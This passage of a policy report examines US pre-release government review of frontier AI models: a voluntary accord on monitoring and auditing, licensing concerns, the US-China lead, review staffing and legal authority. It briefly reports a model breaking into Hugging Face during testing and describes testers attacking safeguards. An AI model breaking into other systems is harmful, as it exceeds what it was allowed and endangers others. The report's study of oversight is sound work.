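De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The public may therefore know less about government testing than it did when the arrangement was informal.

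Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests could help developers train models to pass them and might give attackers ideas. The reason for keeping the length of a review secret is less clear.

### The September accord

The administration's next agreement with developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concerned their internal controls. Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

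*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

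The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood "they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the time that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

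The companies agreed on dates for their commitments at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

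None of these dates delays a model's release. The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the companies have not said when the auditor must finish its work. The auditor also appears to have no say over a release, since it reports to the company's own board. Illinois's audits are stricter because the public gets a summary.

The accord covers accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which a wait before release does not. Its signatories promised to ensure that their models do not break into other systems.

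### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's scheme is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but says officials now set the standard, help decide who gets early access and influence when the public may use a model. It adds that the action against Anthropic shows other developers what could happen if they refuse. De Mooy similarly suggests that companies have probably calculated that they would lose more by resisting than by complying.

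Commercial interest, as well as fear, could explain why developers cooperate. Just Security argues that large developers may want a partnership with the White House because it protects their market position. Fenwick notes that the federal government is also a major customer. A company that waits to release a model because it wants to win contracts is making a commercial choice, although the delay for the public is the same.

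Comparing the scheme with the five parts of an objection window helps separate these claims. Its **trigger** has one advantage over training compute, because the NSA's benchmarks measure hacking ability directly. But the benchmarks are secret, so a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered and has to ask. De Mooy points out that export rules have long published simple thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping secret how officials assess products. She proposes the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests.

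The timetable is much less complete. The order mentions a 30-day period, but the public does not know what starts it, what can extend it, or whether the partner phase that follows has a time limit. A developer planning a launch needs to know when the whole process will end.

The order also doesn't provide a standard for objecting to a release. A high benchmark score makes a model "covered", but it doesn't show that the model is too dangerous to release. Lutnick's phrase about "alignment" with US interests could refer to anything from safeguards against hacking to politics. De Mooy wants officials to choose from a short list of outcomes, including release with conditions and a limited delay for more evidence, and to give written reasons each time.

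Without a public standard, favoritism would be hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee. Outsiders did have reason to wonder about the administration's motives when it restricted Anthropic's models, because it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk".

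The strongest evidence for calling the scheme licensing is its default rule, meaning what happens if the government does not reply. On paper, a developer can release its model after 30 days, or without offering the government any access at all. In practice, OpenAI reportedly widened its launch only after the administration had agreed. If officials had not replied, it would probably have kept waiting, as a developer would under licensing. De Mooy proposes letting a model go ahead when the review period expires unless the government invokes a specific law and explains why, which would make the scheme an objection window.

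The order provides no route of appeal, and a company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge. Anthropic might have contested the export controls in court, but it complied and negotiated instead, and had its models back in less than three weeks, faster than most lawsuits. Other developers would probably do the same, so a right of appeal would be of little use unless someone could rule within days.

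Government testing did become a waiting period for GPT-5.6, and the wait apparently ended with permission. There is weaker evidence that the United States now has a general licensing system. Both episodes came before officials had finished the framework, and one began with a specific report about a model already on sale. Developers who have not seen the framework are unlikely to be following it. Because the government publishes little about its reviews, outsiders cannot easily tell whether GPT-5.6 was an exception or the start of a regular practice.

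The companies involved object more to how the government acted than to the idea of review. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. It wants the same rules for every frontier developer. An OpenAI executive, quoted by Just Security, said the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. The Center for American Progress, which expresses far more distrust of this administration than either company does, would also consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily if the government had to disclose the restriction and the developer could challenge it in court.

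## Would a waiting period slow innovation or cost the lead over China?

Other people in the industry object to government review before release however Congress designs it, and their most influential argument is about China. When President Trump called off the signing of the earlier draft order in May 2026, he said he did not want to get in the way because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had just spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Musk publicly disputed having pressed the White House to shelve the order. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary, but Sacks feared it would work as a licensing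 regime and slow releases.

Critics of a waiting period argue that American companies are only months ahead of their Chinese rivals. They say the best models now help researchers build the next ones, so a short lead could grow into a decisive one, and a short delay could lose it. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that AI companies also complained of a disadvantage against Chinese firms "facing no equivalent requirements". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from a geopolitical analysis firm, adds that limits on release could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

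The complaint about unequal requirements is only partly right, because China's filing process usually delays a new public model by two to five months. That is longer than most of the waits proposed for the United States, although the process largely does not cover later versions. Whether the United States would lose its lead by waiting depends on how long that lead is and how much each wait delays the next model.

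### How long is the lead?

Researchers usually measure the lead by how long ago an American model matched today's best Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind the leading US models. In May, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which Axios said had "all but erased" the American lead (*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). But the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, using Epoch's method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), placed Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind and expected Chinese developers to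 need almost nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On another index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and office tasks, the gap was only about a month and a half.

By September, Western experts generally put the lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested it might grow to nine months.

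Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives around 3%. On Epoch's index, where the best models gain about 14 points a year, a model 3% below a score of 155 would still be about four months behind.

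For a law aimed at hacking, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the gap in general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In October, the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

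### The arithmetic of a wait

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, according to Epoch AI and scaling01. It moved up six version numbers in 336 days, an average of one every 56 days. Anthropic's releases were less regular. It took 111 days to go from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, but only 12 days to go from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

The table compares four possible waiting periods with OpenAI's 56-day interval and with leads of four, six and nine months. The last column uses Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has advanced 14 index points a year since late 2024.

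| Wait | Share of a release interval | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead | Progress in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 30 days | 54% | 25% | 16% | 11% | 1.2 |
| 45 days | 80% | 37% | 25% | 16% | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 161% | 74% | 49% | 33% | 3.5 |

These figures are for a single delay. Suppose OpenAI plans six more releases, 56 days apart, and a law makes each one wait 30 days. If its researchers work on the next model while officials examine the previous one, all six models come out 30 days late but still 56 days apart, so the public lead shrinks by a month in total. But if the company cannot begin one model until the previous one is released, the interval becomes 86 days. The sixth release is then 6 × 30 = 180 days late, which would use up a six-month lead.

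Reality would lie somewhere between the two:

delay of the nth release = d + c × d × (n − 1)

Here d is the wait and c is the share of each wait that delays the next model. If d is 30 days and c is 10%, the sixth release comes out 30 + (0.1 × 30 × 5) = 45 days late.

Nobody has measured c, but it is probably small for a rule that covers only release, because a company can still use an unreleased model internally, including to write code for its successor. scaling01, citing the system card for Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic's staff had the model from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some carryover is likely, because a company that goes a month without sales or users has less money for computing and learns less about the model's faults. A law that also restricted internal use would slow development much more, since the delays could then accumulate.

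The actual delay also depends on when the review starts. If the company tests its model for T days, and a review of R days begins s days into that testing, then

added delay = s + R − T, or zero if that is negative.

The twenty business days of testing in the EU's code of practice come to about 28 calendar days. A 30-day review would add two days to the schedule if it began on the first day of testing, 16 if it began halfway through, and the full 30 if it began when testing ended. A 90-day review would add 62 days even if it began on the first day. But if a review began early, officials would be examining a model that the company might still change.

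A waiting period could also slow Chinese developers a little. They learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and they couldn't distill a new model until they had access to it. Nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation helps them. The US government would have access during the review, so it could do its own defensive work before the public release.

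A wait of 14 or 30 days therefore seems unlikely to end the United States' lead. The objection is much stronger against a 90-day wait, especially if the review starts after the company finishes testing. Such a wait would use up about half of a six-month lead, and each model would still be under review when the company was ready to release the next.

### What GovAI's study of delays can show

The best data on delayed releases concern Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, the researchers checked whether the EU and the UK got the model later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

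They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The study's total of 68 cases appears to count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 cases (82%). Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, which leaves three without a stated cause.

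The study's summary gives the length of only one delay and no average. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although developers there could use it through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans. The UK never waited for a model that held the top rank.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly for models that handle images, audio or video. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but their data end before the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Delays became rarer over time, and none affected public releases in the first five months of 2026. One possible reason is that regulators had by then clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

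These delays are good evidence that companies will hold a product back from a market where they are unsure of the law. A European waiting period might have the same effect, especially on a company like Meta that has often left Europe out. The delays are weaker evidence about compulsory waits in general. Data protection law sets no fixed review period, and no date after which a company can go ahead if the regulator hasn't replied. A company that skipped Europe could also keep selling in the United States, so the delays did not set it back relative to its rivals at home or in China. The sample also contains only four companies, all very large, so we can't tell from it what a wait would do to a start-up.

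John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should treat delay as one factor when they design AI rules.

### Other costs, and who would bear them

Even if China gained nothing, people would wait longer for useful models. ACT, a trade group for app developers, surveyed small technology firms in the EU and UK and estimated that delayed models and launches cost each one between €94,000 and €322,000 a year on average. Six in ten reported delayed access to frontier models. ACT campaigns against such rules, and its estimates combine the effects of late models with those of delays to the firms' own products. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with GovAI's finding that only about one release in nine was late or missing in the EU, but having to wait longer for a useful model is still a loss.

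Delay could do the most damage to security work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A waiting period that shut out every defender would postpone work like this, but a law could let some defenders use a model during the wait, much as Mozilla had access when most people did not. Choosing those defenders would be difficult, because a small hospital's software supplier may need the help more than a famous browser maker but is less likely to be chosen.

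That choice is also part of the worry about favoring incumbents. Kahn reports that when Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested reviewing AI models as the government reviews drugs, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, replied that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". A large company can absorb a month's lost sales and already has lawyers who know the officials. The same delay could put a start-up with one model and little cash out of business. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt almost all start-ups, and a fixed period would at least treat the rest alike. But it would not remove the advantage of firms that get early access as partners.

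Under a waiting period, investors would have to fund a product without knowing when it could go on sale. The present arrangement already has this problem. In July 2026, Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing Washington's policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". That month, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the legal position was unclear. A law with a fixed deadline, after which the company may release the model, should make planning easier. It would help much less if officials could restart the waiting period by requesting more documents, as they can in merger review.

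The objection about political misuse is the hardest to answer. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might begin by asking for guardrails against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. A company that wants to launch before a competitor may give in just to avoid a month's delay, even if officials haven't persuaded it.

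A narrow standard for objecting, written reasons and release by default would make it harder for regulators to object for political reasons. The absence of a law did not protect Anthropic or OpenAI in June either. But a court may need longer than 30 days to decide whether an objection was political, and by then the company has lost the chance to release on time. This risk is a better reason to be cautious about a waiting period than the race with China, and a reason to keep any wait short.

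### What the time could buy

Supporters of a wait mainly want time to fix software before attackers get a new ability. The European think tank CEPS (2026) described Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public as a possible norm, in which developers share dangerous capabilities with defenders first. Judging by Mozilla's figures, a month can help a well-staffed team a great deal.

A repair protects users only once they install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out how to attack the flaws they fixed and broke into six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who use a waiting period to publish repairs may therefore give attackers hints, and 14 days could be too short to get the repairs onto users' computers.

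A waiting period may also be less necessary than its supporters think. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch data showing no rise in cyber incidents since Anthropic released Fable 5. But Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards heavily before release, and that preparation may be why incidents did not rise.

Companies already delay some releases without a law requiring it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners from April 7, and put a model of the same class on general sale on June 9. That was 105 days after Mythos Preview's first internal use, longer than any wait in the table. GovAI also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind among the models released only to selected users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety tests with security partners.

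These examples weaken the claim that a few weeks would be ruinous. A law is still needed because a cautious company risks losing customers to a bolder one. Kahn reports that while Anthropic was restricting Mythos, OpenAI let more partners use GPT-5.5, a nearly comparable model. A common rule removes that disadvantage among American companies, but not between them and foreign ones.

The case for a waiting period is strongest for open weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that they carry "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A month's delay is a small burden if it gives regulators time to check a decision that nobody can reverse.

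But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American law could not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing theirs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's release of R1 in 2025 had already shortened any advantage the United States could gain by withholding models on its own. A waiting period would still give defenders a head start on a new American model, but it would protect them only until a Chinese developer published an equally good model that anyone could download.

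## Could a regulator review a frontier model within a fixed number of days?

Defenders gain little from a waiting period unless officials have the staff to use it. Four weeks is probably enough to test one frontier model for its most dangerous abilities, at least if the testers already know the developer's systems. But several models often arrive at about the same time, and the American center most likely to do the work looks too small to test them all.

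### Who would do the testing

That center is CAISI, which by September 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The UK's AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year (roughly $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the British institute had over three times as many staff as CAISI. If the same ratio applies to technical staff, CAISI has about 30 of them.

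CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and removed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three more senior officials would move to the White House. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, describes six teams, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology, and none of the six was hiring.

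More money may come. The president requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, but IFP estimates the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The British government is adding £120 million to its own institute's funding, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

The EU AI Office's evaluation unit, with 36 staff in August, is probably about as large as CAISI's technical team. The state offices in California and New York have no duty to test models. California has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues and, according to that report, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. A state that wanted to review models itself would have to hire many more testers or pay someone else to test them.

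### What a review involves

A full review would have roughly five parts, some of which can run at the same time:

1. **Getting access.** Testers need the version the developer plans to release and, ideally, one that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
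2. **Finding out what the model can do.** A model may fail a hacking task only because it lacks the right tools. IFP explains that testers have to try different scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps.
3. **Attacking the safeguards.** Testers try to get the release version to help with requests it should refuse.
4. **Testing in classified areas.** Work on weapons may need secret data, secure computers and staff with security clearances.
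5. **Checking and writing up.** IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, partly to see whether it failed because the test question was faulty.

The second part is the hardest to fit into a fixed period. The UK institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator short of time or computing power could therefore meet its deadline and still miss a dangerous ability.

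Classified work could also delay a review. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI's staff would need clearances to receive other agencies' secret material, and that the channels for sharing it don't exist in usable form. CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing, but a new employee may wait months for a clearance, far longer than any review window under discussion.

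Recent reviews have usually taken weeks. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, about three weeks with its o3 model before release and four weeks with GPT-5. Government testing of Fable 5 before its launch also took weeks. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and gave its verdict in May. However, DeepSeek had already published the weights, so CAISI did not have to arrange access.

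These examples show how long testers had, not how long they needed, because the developer usually sets the launch date and the testers do what they can before it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, according to NIST, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the UK institute evaluated over 30 models in two years. These totals are also only a rough guide to how long a review takes, since a single evaluation could be a narrow test of one ability or several months of work.

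### How many reviewers would it take?

A simple formula gives the number of staff needed on average:

reviewers = notices per year × staff-weeks per review ÷ 45

Suppose a full review takes 15 people four weeks, or 60 staff-weeks. No agency has published such a figure. After holidays and training, one person can reasonably work 45 weeks a year. Five developers with six releases a year each, slightly slower than OpenAI's recent pace, would send 30 notices.

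30 × 60 ÷ 45 = 40 reviewers

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so 40 reviewers would cost $14 million, nearly all of CAISI's 2026 funding. CAISI probably has only about 30 technical staff now, and some of them study Chinese models or write guidelines. IFP's plan for a fully funded center includes $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring AI, enough for about 39 people.

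A lower threshold would greatly change the numbers. Suppose it covered 50 developers, each with four releases a year. The table also includes a version in which officials spend two staff-weeks on a first look at each notice and fully review one in ten.

| | 5 developers, full reviews | 50 developers, full reviews | 50 developers, first look, then 10% in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a year | 30 | 200 | 200 |
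| Staff-weeks a year | 1,800 | 12,000 | 1,600 |
| Reviewers needed | 40 | 267 | 36 |
| Staff cost | $14 million | $93 million | $13 million |

Reviewing every model from 50 developers would probably take more technical staff than CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have together. If the regulator screened the 200 notices for those models well, handling them would take fewer people than 30 full reviews.

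### When several notices arrive together

With 30 notices a year and a four-week window, officials would review an average of 2.3 models at a time, but some weeks would be busier. If notices arrived at random, at least three models would be under review about 40% of the time. Reviewing three models at once would take 45 people, and reviewing five would take 75.

Developers also have reason to launch close together, since each wants to respond quickly to a rival's new model. Fable 5's launch and OpenAI's planned date for GPT-5.6 were only 17 days apart.

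Suppose five notices arrive on the same day at an agency with 40 reviewers. In four weeks, the reviewers can do at most 160 staff-weeks of work, but the five reviews need 300. The agency can finish two reviews and most of a third, or do about half of each.

The default rule then determines who is harmed by the shortage. Under an objection window, all five models may go ahead after four weeks, however little the officials have checked. The public bears the risk, while the developers lose nothing and might even gain by sending their notices in a busy week. OpenAI's proposal for government testing would let developers release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that this rule would constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded.

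Under licensing, the five models would wait until officials had finished, which would take seven and a half weeks if no other work arrived. But an agency with just enough staff for an average year would clear the backlog only in a quiet period. The delay would hurt developers and their customers, and a government could deliberately hold back a company by leaving agency posts empty. The companies would, however, have a strong reason to lobby for a better-funded agency.

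Khan suggests a compromise in which officials who miss the deadline get a time-limited extension before the developer may release the model. In this example, two more weeks would give officials 240 staff-weeks in total, enough for four of the five reviews. One model would still be released without a full review, but that seems better than three. The extension would need to be automatic and available only once, or it could turn into licensing.

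### How merger agencies manage

US merger agencies avoid most of this problem by investigating very few deals in depth. In the fiscal year ending September 2022, companies reported 3,152 deals, and the agencies issued second requests in 47 of them, or about 1.5%, according to their annual report to Congress. If an AI regulator needed to investigate only 1.5% of 200 notices, it would do three full reviews a year, and 13 people could handle the whole caseload.

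An AI regulator probably couldn't manage with so few full reviews. Merger officials can often see from the forms that two companies don't compete, or that they have many rivals. A form can't show whether a model can find a new software flaw, and a quick test may miss the ability. Models near the frontier are also more alike than mergers. If one developer's latest model is dangerously good at hacking, its rivals' next models may well be too, so a regulator might want to examine half of the models it is notified about instead of one in seventy. With 200 notices, that would take more than 140 reviewers.

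The comparison with merger review also makes small agencies look a little more capable than they are. The FTC alone has more than 1,000 employees, although many of them do other work. The merger agencies have decades of experience with markets that change fairly slowly, while an AI tester's best benchmark may be out of date within a year.

Triage could still work for a lower threshold if officials used it mainly to set aside models well behind the frontier. If a small company said its model matched one already on sale and had similar safeguards, officials would need to do little more than check that claim. Triage should be stricter for developers that plan to publish a model's weights, because a mistake would then be permanent.

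### Fees, outside testers and earlier access

Fees could pay for reviewers without Congress having to raise a budget each year. At $350,000 per employee, 60 staff-weeks cost about $470,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that California counts as a large developer. Companies already pay fees for merger reviews, which ranged from $30,000 to $2.39 million per deal in 2025. But the government also has to let the agency spend the money and hire people. CAISI hires only US citizens and competes for them with companies that pay much more. An agency funded by five companies might also hesitate to annoy one of them, so the fee should not depend on the result.

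Accredited private evaluators could add staff in busy periods. Khan doubts that they should do most of the work, because few qualified firms exist and someone would have to certify them first. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster to set up and more independent. Her argument is weaker if the threshold is lower, because there would be many more notices.

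The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified evaluations. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. According to the paper, adding another assessor would take extra time. Checking these evaluations is a narrower task than reviewing every model, but a regulator could also hire the centers when several notices arrive together.

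Officials also need a way to stop the clock when a notice is incomplete. Otherwise a developer could leave out its test results, or provide a model that keeps going offline, and wait for the deadline to pass. But officials could misuse this power to delay a review by repeatedly asking for more documents. A law could limit this by listing what a complete notice contains and giving the regulator perhaps five working days to say what is missing. The clock would then stop only until the developer supplied the missing items.

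Continuous access would probably help most. CAISI already tests some models before release, so its staff can prepare their tools on early versions. If they could do 40 of the 60 staff-weeks before the formal notice, each review would need only five people during the four-week window. Five simultaneous reviews would need 25 people, which CAISI might manage even at its present size by assigning most of its technical staff. The total work would not fall, and the testers would have to repeat some of it if the developer changed the model late in training.

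This arrangement now depends on developers' consent, so a company in a hurry could offer access late or not at all. A law with a short review window would therefore need to require access during training. That would let officials see a company's unfinished work and give spies another place to look for it. These are real drawbacks, but probably smaller than those of a review that starts from nothing when the window opens.

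## What legal authority would a US federal waiting period need?

A federal agency can restrict what companies do only if Congress has given it that power by statute. CAISI has no such power over model releases. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the statute governing its parent body, NIST, provides no way to enforce standards or penalize companies that ignore them. A compulsory wait would therefore need some other law. The government has broad powers over defense production, emergencies and exports, but none of them seems to allow a general waiting period for domestic releases.

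### Why an executive order is not enough

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. In a separate opinion that has since become the usual guide, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

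An executive order that made AI developers wait without authority from a statute would at best fall into the middle category of Justice Jackson's Youngstown framework, where the president's power is uncertain. It would also regulate ordinary domestic business, which the Constitution leaves mainly to Congress. An analysis in Just Security predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked at least a plausible basis in a statute. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by asking developers to cooperate.

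A president can also set conditions on federal purchases, for example by refusing to buy from developers that don't wait 30 days. That would bind only companies that want federal contracts. Courts might also block such a condition, since several appeals courts blocked President Biden's attempt to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19.

### How clear the statute must be

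A president who relied on an old, general statute would run into the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" before it claims a power of extraordinary economic or political significance (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had a statutory power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and in 2015 it used that power to push utilities from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized the agency to restructure the energy market.

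Mark and Scher are certain that approval rules for AI models would raise a major question. They seem right, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made it even harder to base a waiting period on an old statute. Before then, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may give weight to the agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, but an agency that had only just begun to read a 1950 law as giving it power over AI would struggle to show consistency.

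The U.S. Supreme Court most recently tested the reach of an old emergency law in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. On February 20, 2026, six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, so that part of the ruling does not bind lower courts. Those three said the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, partly because tariffs concern foreign affairs, an argument that would be much weaker for a domestic waiting period.

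Congress can also err in the other direction, by giving an agency a power without guidance on how to use it. The Constitution requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The risk of an AI law failing this test is small, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935 and has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest".

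### The Defense Production Act

Biden's reporting rule used only the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act. Title I contains much stronger powers. It lets the president make companies accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of other work, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the power to prioritize defense contracts as well established. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum between military and civilian production.

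A government lawyer could try to base a waiting period on the allocation power. Access to a model over the internet is a service, so the president might allocate all of it to federal testers and selected defenders for 30 days, and none to the public. The power is worded broadly enough to make this a serious argument.

It has two weaknesses, though. First, before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting that market. Mark and Scher accept that advanced chips might count as scarce, but not a model's weights, which anyone who has them can copy. The government might reply that online access is a service, not a material. Second, the Act is meant to secure supplies for defense, whereas a waiting period would keep a product from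 the public even if the armed forces had all they wanted.

A priority contract under the Defense Production Act could probably give testers early access to a model. But by default, the Act's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, which might include a version of the model without safeguards. Even if the company had to accept the contract, it could release the model to the public on the same day it gave the government access.

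No court has ruled on how Title I of the Defense Production Act applies to AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the same week, according to Lawfare. Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on a model, so even a ruling in his favor would have done little to settle whether the government can use the Act to delay a model's release.

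The Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, and companies that follow these agreements can be protected from antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to promise one another a 30-day wait, but any of them could refuse to join.

Title I may expire soon anyway. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the stopgap in early September, which is consistent with the Act's continued use in October. Unless Congress extends them again, most of the Act's powers seem to have only days left.

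### Emergency economic powers

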